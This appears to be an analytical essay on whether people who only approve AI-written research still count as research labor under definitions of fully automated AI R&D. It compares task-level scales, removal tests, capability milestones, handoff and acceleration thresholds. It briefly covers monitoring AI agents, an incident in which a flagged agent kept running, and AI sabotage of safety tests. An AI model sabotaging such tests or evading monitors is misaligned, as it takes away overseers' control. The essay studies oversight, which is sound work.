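# Whether people who only check AI research count as remaining research labor

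## What does it mean to say that only checkers are left?

AI research is the work of building and improving AI systems, which includes finding better training methods, writing code, running experiments and testing the results. AI companies now hand much of this work to AI systems, and forecasters, executives and governments talk about the "full automation of AI research", the point at which the companies will have handed over all of it. Whether anyone has reached that point depends partly on what AI can do and partly on how the milestone is defined. The definition's counting rule says which people still count as research labor. A checker is a person whose only part in a piece of research is to examine, approve or reject what AI produced. If only checkers remain at a laboratory and AI does the rest of the work, whether its research counts as fully automated can depend on the counting rule.

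Theoretical computer science already has cases close to this. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins a group of towns. A linear-time algorithm finds it in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, and a deterministic one makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers already had a randomized linear-time algorithm, and a deterministic one that missed linear time only by an extremely slow-growing factor. Closing that gap was a famous open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent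 about two years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, which worked "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The three authors did more than check the proof, because they report simplifying and clarifying it as well as verifying it. Verifying establishes whether a proof is correct but doesn't change it. Simplifying means finding a shorter or cleaner argument, which is a mathematical contribution in its own right, and clarifying affects how many other people can use the result. Three experts who only read an AI's proof line by line, found it correct and posted it unchanged would be checkers in the full sense, and it would be harder to say whether they had done research.

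Another paper from the same month, *Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (2026), includes a checklist of where AI contributed. A "Yes" means AI contributed at the level of a human co-author. The authors mark "No" for asking the research question and "Yes" for the approach, the proofs and the writing. They had proposed improving on a procedure from earlier work. ChatGPT-6 Astra came up with the idea they call novel, which was to have the algorithm minimize a second quantity alongside the first, and wrote the entire first draft. The authors then checked every proof by hand, but they also mark "Yes" for AI's help in checking for bugs.

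Sometimes software does the checking instead of a person. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with certificates from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. For the certified results, software had verified the proofs before mathematicians could follow them. Software can seldom check AI research this way, because a proof checker cannot certify that an experiment addresses the right question or that a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one.

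### Doing, directing, checking, authorizing

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list that adds communication and the study of other people's work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has a much more detailed list of more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong.

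A person can direct AI research, do it, check it, or authorize what follows from it. For example, suppose a team at an AI company wonders whether a stricter filter on its training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Someone picks this question over twenty others. Someone writes the filter, trains one small model with it and one without, and keeps the runs from crashing. Someone reads the scores and concludes that the filter helps. A colleague checks the code and analysis for mistakes. Finally, someone with authority over the budget decides to use the filter in a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

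Doing AI research includes writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results, and AI has taken over most of this work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work.

Directing, or direction-setting, means deciding which research questions and experiments to pursue. Favaro and Clark describe a project in which people did little else. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the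 gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The rubric is hard to classify because it was used for checking, but people wrote it before there was anything to check. It belongs with directing because it set the agents' goal.

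People still have this role for now. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a session off course. A separate Claude model judged the results and preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

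A checker judges whether work is sound, while an authorizer decides whether a consequential step should go ahead. The two roles are easy to confuse because the same person often does both with one click. But an authorizer may refuse sound work because the money is needed elsewhere or the resulting model looks dangerous. Chan and colleagues treat training runs, deployments and the ranking of research agendas as the high-stakes decisions to watch. They also propose that companies keep lists of which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each requires.

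Checking is harder to separate from directing. A reviewer who sends an analysis back with the note "wrong baseline, compare it with last year's model" has chosen the next experiment, and so has someone who picks five of two hundred sound results to follow up. For only checkers to be left in the strict sense, people must also have stopped making these choices, so that they only accept or reject work and AI decides what happens next.

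Favaro and Clark describe one future in which people still set research directions and judge results, and another in which AI systems build their own successors while people move most of their effort to oversight, validation and verification. "Only checkers are left" describes the second future. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to the first for now.

### What a milestone is for

An automation milestone is a stated condition that is either met or not met on a given date, such as "AI does all the research at the leading company". Forecasters want one so that the dates they predict refer to something specific. Epoch AI notes that many experts expect fully automated AI research, in the broad sense of AI doing the research itself, to speed up progress so much that it sets off an "intelligence explosion". Without a direct measure, forecasters have extended trends in computing power or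 in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI's task list is meant to supply a more direct measure, such as the share of research tasks that AI has automated.

Wording matters a good deal when a milestone becomes a yes-or-no question. The forecasting firm FutureSearch put one such question at 43 percent, citing deep ambiguity over whether a particular announcement met the requirement that the system be "autonomous". It also gave about a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report before the end of 2027 that it has crossed one of its own alert thresholds for automated machine-learning research.

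Chan and colleagues mention that governments could also use a milestone to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and how to match regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. Toner and colleagues, reporting on an expert workshop, name two dangers that motivate such rules: people may lose the ability to understand and control AI research, and faster progress may leave them less time to respond.

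These two dangers call for different counting rules. Someone worried about speed cares about checkers only to the extent that they slow research down or make it better. Someone worried about control cares whether a person understands the work and can stop it, even if the company would move faster without that person. A forecaster could therefore call a laboratory fully automated while a regulator found real human involvement there, without either of them getting the facts wrong.

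### Four measures of the labor that remains

The simplest measure is headcount. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number and seniority of researchers at AI companies and treating a fall as a sign of automation. This sign may come late because, as Toner and colleagues point out, companies could sideline employees well before hiring and firing patterns change.

Measuring hours is more revealing, because it can show when a researcher still has the job but now spends the day reviewing. Chan and colleagues propose using software to track how researchers divide their time, including time spent on oversight.

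The third measure is the wage bill. Chan and colleagues measure it indirectly through the capital share, the percentage of all AI research spending that goes to computing. Most of the remainder is pay. Accountants already collect these numbers, but a company's capital share will also rise if it trains bigger models, whoever does the research.

The last measure is how much progress would be lost if the people left. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra uses it to define full automation as the point when the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. This measure can differ from the other three. Cotra notes that machines do an enormous amount of the work of farming, yet without people output would fall by 100 percent because the machines would stand idle.

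In a hypothetical case, ten people approve the output of 1,000 AI agents. The people work 40 hours a week and cost $10 million a year in total. The agents run around the clock and cost $90 million a year in total.

| Measure | How to work it out | The ten people's share |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10 out of 1,010 workers | about 1% |
| Hours | 400 out of 168,400 a week | about 0.2% |
| Wage bill | $10 million out of $100 million | 10% |
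| Progress lost | the slowdown if all ten leave | anywhere from 0 to 100% |

The figure of 1,000 in the first row depends on what counts as a single worker, because an agent can start further agents. Even so, people are a small minority on each of the first three measures, and only the fourth leaves open how important they are.

If the ten approve everything that reaches them, removing them does no harm and may even help, because the agents no longer have to wait. Cotra compares this to a chess player who teams up with a computer and defers to it on every move: the human is "pure deadweight". But if the company's systems accept no change without a human signature, removing the ten stops everything, even if they never read what they sign. The rule causes that stoppage, and management could quickly repeal it. Anyone who uses this measure has to decide whether removing the people also removes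 the signature requirement.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how errors spread. Suppose 5 of every 100 results are wrong and the ten people catch all of them without causing delay, leaving 95 sound results. Without the checkers, the 5 wrong results stay in circulation. If each one spoils 4 sound results that build on it, 75 remain, a loss of 21 percent, which is below Cotra's 25 percent line. If each one spoils 10, only 45 remain, and the loss is 53 percent, which is above the line even though the checkers' work is the same.

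### The candidate answers

On one view, everyone who only checks AI research still counts as remaining research labor. If research cannot go forward without a person's approval, that person is still part of producing it, and an outsider can verify that the approval is required without judging how good it is. But under this rule, a company could keep a single employee clicking "approve" and never count as fully automated, whatever its AI systems were doing.

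A second answer is that people who only check don't count. On this view, they supervise research without doing it, like a board that approves a research budget. Khanna, Putterman and Song would still count because they also simplified the proof, but three colleagues who had only verified it would not. This view is hard to reconcile with the case in which removing the checkers cuts progress by 53 percent, because a loss that large suggests they were contributing research labor.

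The third answer counts only checkers whose rejections keep bad work out. It excludes rubber-stamp reviewers, who would approve the work whether or not it was sound. This answer fits the arithmetic best but is the hardest to apply, because an observer can't tell a checker who approves a hundred sound results in a row from one who has stopped reading.

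## How do current definitions of automated AI research treat people who check?

Few definitions of automated AI research include an explicit rule about checkers. Whether a checker counts usually depends on what the definition measures. Some definitions measure how AI and people divide a task, while others measure what would happen if the people left, what AI can do, who has the authority to decide, or the speed of progress. A checker can count as remaining research labor by one of these measures but not by another.

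### Rating tasks from 0 to 5

Epoch AI rates the automation of each task on its list from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI adds nothing. At AL1, it is occasionally useful, for example to look something up or polish a write-up. At AL2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives the work and "reviews everything". At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At AL4, AI leads and completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At AL5, AI does the task from end to end with "little or no human involvement".

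People who approve outputs therefore appear at level 4, and on a literal reading a task stays there as long as someone has to approve the result. But the person at level 4 does more than check. They also make the high-level request and course-correct, which is a form of directing because it means telling the AI to do something else. If people only have to accept or reject the result, the task has gone beyond level 4 as Epoch AI describes it, but it reaches level 5 only if accepting or rejecting counts as "little" involvement.

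The rubric gives no figure for "little". Ten minutes spent approving a month of AI work would probably qualify, but three weeks spent checking it line by line probably wouldn't. Oddly, this means a task may rise from level 4 to level 5 because a careful checker was replaced by one who hardly reads anything.

Checking can also be a task of its own. Epoch AI's list includes monitoring training runs and some authorization decisions, such as whether to commit a large amount of computing to scaling up a project. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that the list leaves out the decision to relax the monitoring of AI agents. If people still watch the training runs themselves, monitoring gets a low rating however little they do elsewhere. So a laboratory where only checkers remain might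 score 4 or 5 on writing experiment code and 1 or 2 on monitoring.

Turning this scale into a yes-or-no milestone requires a rule about how many tasks must reach which level. If every task must reach level 5, one person checking the AI's work is enough to keep a laboratory from counting as fully automated. If level 4 is enough, a laboratory can count as fully automated even if it employs many checkers, or if people still correct the AI's course every day.

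Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and presents the list as a first attempt. It also warns that a list based on how people work now would leave out the important work if AI made progress by a very different route. Reviewing AI output in bulk could become a large job that a list of today's tasks barely covers.

### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the first of these. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, then sorted them into a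 tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

By the index's measure, more than 90 percent of the work in August 2026 was at level 3 or above. Claude led 26 percent of the work, which is level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously. That leaves at least 64 percent at level 3, where people still make the decisions, so Anthropic was some way from having only checkers left.

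The index is most useful for showing change over time. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large for borderline ratings to explain, provided the judge applied the same standard to both months. The level is less certain because Claude rated Claude's contribution. Using a separate judge helps, but similar models can make the same mistakes.

The judge is also unlikely to distinguish a careful checker from a reviewer who approves work without examining it, because both leave the same approval in the work records.

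Pistillo and colleagues raise a different problem. A company-wide share can hide "closed loops", lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could be scattered, two or three to a line, with people closely involved in the tasks around them. Or AI could lead all ten tasks in two of the lines, plus six tasks elsewhere. The index is 26 percent in both cases, but in the second, two lines of research already run with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research where AI leads every task.

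The zero at level 5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that Claude can't yet finish any of this work alone or that company rules require a person to approve it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more research. If Anthropic adopts that requirement and people take the review seriously, those decisions will stay below level 5 however capable Claude becomes.

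Under the definition of level 4, a person still makes the high-level request and approves the output. Commentators have nonetheless inferred a good deal from the word "leads". Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern behind the index as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Pistillo and colleagues go further and take the 26 percent to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI. The definition doesn't support that reading, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves write later in the same report that consequential go or no-go decisions remain under human control.

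### Taking the people away

Cotra's removal test, on Planned Obsolescence, measures how much people contribute rather than how involved they are. Her threshold for full automation is a slowdown of less than 25 percent if the technical staff left. She calls this threshold "pretty arbitrary" and places it on a longer path with three named stages.

Adequacy comes when AI can make any progress without people, however slow. Before that point, removing the people would eliminate all output. Parity comes when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. Supremacy comes when removing the people would speed up progress. Cotra's 25 percent line falls somewhat past parity. The two losses that define parity needn't add up to 100 percent, because people and machines depend on each other. For example, farming would lose all its yields without people and well over 90 percent of them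 without machines.

Cotra thinks AI research hasn't reached adequacy yet, though she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had. She expects that if AI agents replaced everyone tomorrow, they would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She also doubts anyone will notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it.

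A lab where only checkers remain has probably passed adequacy, because AI does everything except accept and reject. It has almost certainly passed parity, since a handful of checkers couldn't replace the AI. Whether it meets the 25 percent line depends on how much the checking is worth, and three details of Cotra's test affect that.

The result of the test depends partly on what replaces the checkers. When Cotra imagines removing everyone, she puts teams of AI agents in their jobs, so AI reviewers would presumably do the checking. This version of the test counts only the errors that a human checker catches and an AI reviewer would miss. In the earlier example, each of 5 uncaught errors spoiled 10 sound results, so removing the checkers meant losing 53 percent of the sound work. If AI reviewers catch 4 of the 5 errors, 85 of the 95 sound results survive. The loss is then about 11 percent,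 which puts the same people doing the same work below the 25 percent line.

The time checking takes also affects whether a laboratory meets the definition. In the milder version of the example, the laboratory gets 95 sound results from a batch of 100 with checkers and 75 without checkers or AI reviewers. If a batch takes six days with human review and four days without it, the laboratory produces about 16 sound results a day with its checkers and about 19 without them. By Cotra's definition, this laboratory has reached supremacy, even though the checkers catch every error.

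The wording also affects whose work counts. Cotra measures technical progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. A checker who keeps faulty code out of a training run may raise those scores, but one who looks for signs that an AI agent has sabotaged a safety test probably won't. Removing the second checker could make the resulting model far more dangerous without changing its scores. The test also removes only technical staff, so a chief executive or board member who must approve a training run would remain.

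### What AI could do

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, defines its milestones by what AI can do. Its *Timelines Forecast* describes a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments "but not ideation/prioritization".

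Whether a company meets the definition depends on what it could run, regardless of how many engineers it employs or what they work on. A company could reach the milestone while its whole staff still wrote code by hand, and a rule requiring a human signature on every change wouldn't affect whether it qualified.

Whether the milestone involves human checking depends on what counts as "accomplishing" a task. For a company with 200 research engineers, the milestone requires 6,000 agents, and if the best engineer finishes one task a day, the agents finish 180,000 between them. If a task counts as accomplished only after a person has approved it, each engineer has to approve 900 a day, or one every 32 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Nobody could check code properly at that rate. The milestone can therefore be reached only if a task counts as accomplished when the AI finishes it, or if people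 approve tasks without properly checking them.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, also quotes the next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher" that can do "the job of the best human AI researcher" faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. That job surely includes checking, since good researchers spend much of their time looking for mistakes in their own and their colleagues' results. So if a careful human checker still catches errors that every AI reviewer misses, AI can't yet do the whole job. Once AI reviewers catch as much as the best person would, human checkers no longer affect whether the milestone has been reached, even if the company keeps hundreds of them.

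People disagree about how much the job covers. The critique points out that AI research involves much more than designing, running and analyzing experiments, including collecting data, managing training runs, evaluating safety and doing informal "vibe checks" of how a model behaves. In the discussion below it, one participant said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, which surprised the critique's author. One of the forecasters replied that the scope was everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities, and that he was mostly inclined to leave out activities they don't do.

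Under that reply, whether the definition covers approving AI-written research depends on which year "currently" refers to. When the forecast came out in 2025, few researchers spent their days doing this, so a strict reading could exclude it. By late 2026 it had become part of the job at the leading companies, so the same wording would include it.

The critique also suggests that if the amount of human supervision AI needs isn't shrinking across a broad range of tasks, this would be evidence that the forecast is too optimistic. The amount AI needs can differ from the amount it gets. A company may keep supervising AI out of habit or caution after the need has passed, or stop early to save time.

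### Who is allowed to decide

Pistillo and colleagues define the milestone by authority as well as ability. They call the process by which companies delegate research to AI agents "handoff", and they divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the research work itself, such as writing code and preparing data. Review covers monitoring agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making covers setting direction and giving authorization. Handoff is complete once AI agents develop their successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". Until then it is a matter of degree. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have delegated execution the most and decision-making the least, and that people review only a tiny fraction of what agents do.

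This is the only one of the five approaches that explicitly mentions checkers, and it is the strictest. Handoff is incomplete as long as one person reviews anything. AI agents must have "both the capability and the authority" to do all three jobs. If a company's AI could check its own work perfectly but wasn't allowed to, the company would meet the definition in *AI 2027* but would not have completed handoff.

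Taken literally, the definition implies that even a rubber-stamp reviewer prevents completion. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, much of which concerns human approval that no longer means anything. Pistillo and colleagues warn that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision", and they propose planting flawed proposals among genuine ones to see how many of the flawed ones people overrule. They also describe the time between an AI agent's harmful action and a person's response as "temporary, unintentional Handoff". In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If an agent counts as having control during those hours because nobody has stopped it, then an agent whose work someone always approves should count as having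 control permanently. The definition would be more consistent if it required review that could change the outcome.

Pistillo and colleagues want more rules that require a person to sign off. They recommend that companies list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as large training runs and deployments. A company that kept to such a list could never complete handoff, whatever its AI could do. That suits a regulator worried about losing control, but it gives a forecaster a milestone that depends more on company policy than on what AI can do.

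The companies use looser definitions. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that automated AI research can "involve varying degrees of human supervision", and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could happen in a weaker form "even while people remain involved". By that definition, OpenAI could announce automated AI research while still employing a full staff of checkers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which also leaves room for recursive self-improvement that people do oversee. IT之家's report on Anthropic's index, by contrast, describes recursive self-improvement as AI developing the next generation entirely on its own, which would rule out checkers.

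### How fast research goes

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks often define thresholds for automated research by its effect on the pace of progress. Pistillo and colleagues quote the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and report that Anthropic has said it may soon meet that threshold.

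The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest level for AI self-improvement at either an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Both frameworks thus had one threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress and another based on what AI can do. The thresholds based on what AI can do treat people who check much as *AI 2027* does.

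Under an effect threshold, checkers matter only because checking takes time and prevents errors. Suppose a generation of improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, so OpenAI's threshold is 4 weeks. If AI finishes the work in 3 weeks and people spend another 2 weeks reviewing it, the total is 5 weeks and the company does not reach the threshold. If the review shrinks to a one-day formality, the company reaches it. The research might be no more automated than before, but it would be less well checked, so a warning at that point is arguably appropriate.

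AI research can also speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company's argument overlooked this possibility. By November it was happening. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the difference. People at Anthropic still made the decisions in most of the work.

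AI could also do all the research without speeding up progress much, if experiments had to queue for computer chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who think that a company staffed by all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is made today. An effect threshold could therefore miss a laboratory that was short of chips, even if no people worked there.

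It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed one of these thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although METR had unusually good access to internal data, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

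The words "attributable to AI" are part of the difficulty. Suppose AI produces research twice as fast as people did, but a tenth of it is badly wrong, and the company can use the research only because careful checkers remove that tenth. The speedup would disappear without the AI, but it might also disappear without the checkers. Crediting all of it to AI is therefore a choice to count the checkers' contribution as zero.

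### Five definitions and three people

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI does everything except the final approval, which could fall to one of three people. A careful checker catches errors that AI reviewers miss. A rubber-stamp reviewer approves everything, and the company could do without the step. A signatory also signs without reading, but company rules forbid any training run without the signature. The table shows whether each person, if they were the only one left, would keep the research from counting as fully automated under each definition.

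| Definition | Careful checker | Rubber-stamp reviewer | Signatory required by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 on the task scale | Yes, unless the checking takes very little time | Probably not, if a click is "little" involvement | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Removal test, slowdown under 25% | Only if removal costs 25% or more | No | Only if the rule stays in force |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Yes, because AI can't yet do the whole job | No | No |
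| Complete handoff | Yes | Yes, on the literal wording | Yes |
| Acceleration threshold | Only if review slows progress below the line | No, unless approvals cause long waits | No, unless signatures cause long waits |

The definitions come closest to agreeing about the careful checker, though even there the removal test and the acceleration threshold depend on numbers. A laboratory could be working at five times its 2024 speed and still lose 53 percent of its progress if its checkers left. Such a laboratory would cross OpenAI's 2025 speed threshold but fail Cotra's test and fall short of complete handoff.

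The definitions differ most on the two people who don't read. Under the literal wording of the handoff definition, either of them can keep a company from reaching the milestone indefinitely, while neither makes any difference under the capability definition.

The signatory's case also shows that some definitions can give different answers when only an office policy changes. Suppose the company repeals the signature rule. If the signatory was the last person involved, handoff is then complete. A removal test that keeps existing rules in place would put the loss from removing the signatory at 100 percent before the repeal and zero after it. Under the superhuman researcher definition, nothing would change, because the AI is the same before and after.

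## Does approval count if the approver does not really check?

There is a short argument for not counting people who approve research without reading it:

1. Verification is work that makes acceptance depend on soundness, so that flawed research is less likely to get through than sound research.
2. A rubber-stamp reviewer would approve the research whether or not it was sound.
3. Rubber-stamp approval therefore adds no verification.
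4. Verification is all that a checker contributes to research.
5. A rubber-stamp reviewer therefore isn't doing research and shouldn't count as remaining research labor.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. A critic can therefore dispute only what verification is, who would have approved the work anyway, and whether checkers contribute anything else.

### What checking does to the error rate

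Suppose a share *e* of the AI's results are flawed. A checker rejects a share *d* of the flawed results, which is the catch rate, and a share *a* of the sound ones, which is the false-rejection rate. Then:

error rate among approved work = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The error rate after checking is the number of flawed results that get through divided by the number of all results that get through. If 100 results have an error rate of 20 percent, and the checker has a catch rate of 80 percent and a false-rejection rate of 10 percent, the checker rejects 16 of the 20 flawed results and 8 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves 4 flawed results among 76 approved ones, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

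A rubber-stamp reviewer rejects nothing, so the error rate stays at 20 percent. It also stays there whenever a reviewer rejects flawed and sound results at the same rate (*d* = *a*). For example, a reviewer might spend three weeks on the same 100 results and reject 30 percent of each kind. That leaves 14 flawed results among the 70 approved, which is still 20 percent, because the formula does not include time spent reviewing. A reviewer who rejects 10 percent of flawed work and 30 percent of sound work, perhaps because the sound results look more surprising, raises the error rate to about 24 percent.

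Long hours and many rejections don't prove that someone is verifying anything. Verifying a result is also different from understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless", and points out that level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person approves the outputs, doesn't require the person to understand them. But a checker may have no idea why a method works and still rerun the experiment on fresh data, rejecting the result if the gain disappears. That is verification, because acceptance depends on whether the result is sound. A reviewer can also understand a result, notice the flaw and approve it anyway because the deadline is tomorrow. Comprehension makes good checking more likely, and it matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of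 the research.

The word "makes" in the first premise also matters. Suppose an AI reviewer examines the 100 results with the same catch rate and false-rejection rate as the careful checker, and a person then approves everything it passes. About 5 percent of the approved results are wrong, and that rate would be the same without the person. The person is in the same position as the chess player described on Planned Obsolescence who defers to the computer on every move.

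To measure what a person adds, we have to start from the 76 results that the AI reviewer lets through. If the person rejects 3 of the 4 remaining flawed results and none of the sound ones, the error rate falls from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, and the person is verifying. Someone who agrees with the AI reviewer every time is in the chess player's position, however attentively they read.

Some researchers may be close to approving work without really checking it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who says researchers have little choice but to have one copy of the model read what another has written. Both describe people who see the work mostly through an AI's account of it and so will have trouble catching what the AI missed, though neither says that people have stopped overruling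 the models.

### Who would have approved it anyway?

The second premise is about how a reviewer would have handled flawed work, but the approval record shows only how they handled the work they got. The less often the AI is wrong, the less a perfect approval record reveals about the reviewer. The careful checker in the example approves 76 percent of what arrives, so the chance that they would approve 100 results in a row is less than one in a hundred billion. A reviewer with that record almost certainly doesn't have the catch and rejection rates in the example. But if only 1 percent of the results are flawed, a checker who catches 80 percent of the flawed ones and never rejects sound work has about a 45 percent chance of approving 100 in a row.

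People who approve without checking may also have good reasons. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic model of bosses and subordinates, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, the boss and the subordinate can each learn, with effort, which of several projects are worthwhile. If the boss has learned this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she could still overrule her subordinate, but she would risk choosing something worse, so she "rubber-stamps" his proposal. This gives him real authority, though she keeps the formal authority.

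For example, suppose the boss formally makes every decision on the organization chart, but she informs herself about only 30 percent of them, and her subordinate informs himself about 80 percent. She has real authority in 30 percent of cases. In another 56 percent (80 percent of the remaining 70), she approves his proposal without being informed herself. In the last 14 percent, neither knows enough to propose anything, so nothing goes ahead.

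Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. A boss with too many subordinates can't look into each proposal. Urgency has a similar effect, because waiting for a proper investigation costs money and having less time makes the investigation more cursory. A boss who expects the subordinate's interests to match hers closely enough does best to approve at once without checking. Their example of bad timing is a thesis jury whose outside members get involved only when the thesis arrives and usually have to accept it.

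Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output overload reviewers, who must either approve it without really checking or hand the reviewing to more AI agents. They cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026.

The error formula supports the point about trust. When 20 percent of results are flawed, the careful checker removes 16 flawed results and rejects 8 sound ones out of every 100, so checking is worthwhile if accepting a flawed result does more harm than losing half a sound one. When 1 percent are flawed, the same checker removes 80 flawed results and rejects 990 sound ones out of every 10,000. Checking is then worthwhile only if accepting a flawed result does more harm than losing about 12 sound ones. The checker is as good as before and, by the first premise, is still verifying,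 but a company that cared only about output might reasonably tell them to stop.

A checker can also seem to be rubber-stamping when they are deliberately letting minor flaws pass. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who knows a proposal isn't the best one but approves it because the matter is minor and overruling people too often discourages them. She intervenes only on important matters. A checker might likewise let a clumsy chart through but stop a faulty training recipe. This person could have a very low catch rate across all flaws, yet their approval of the recipe depends on whether it is sound. The second premise is false of them, so the argument doesn't apply.

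### What else an approver might contribute

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because an approver who never reads anything may still affect the research.

People often prepare their work more carefully when they expect someone to examine it. If the prospect of review cut the AI's error rate from 20 to 10 percent, the error rate among approved results would fall to 10 percent even if the reviewer rejected nothing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified them more and deferred less to automation. Oversight can also reduce effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more often the boss intervenes, the less effort the subordinate puts into finding good projects, since she may overrule him anyway. They contrast this with cases such as tax evasion, where everyone already knows what counts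 as misbehavior and closer inspection improves conduct.

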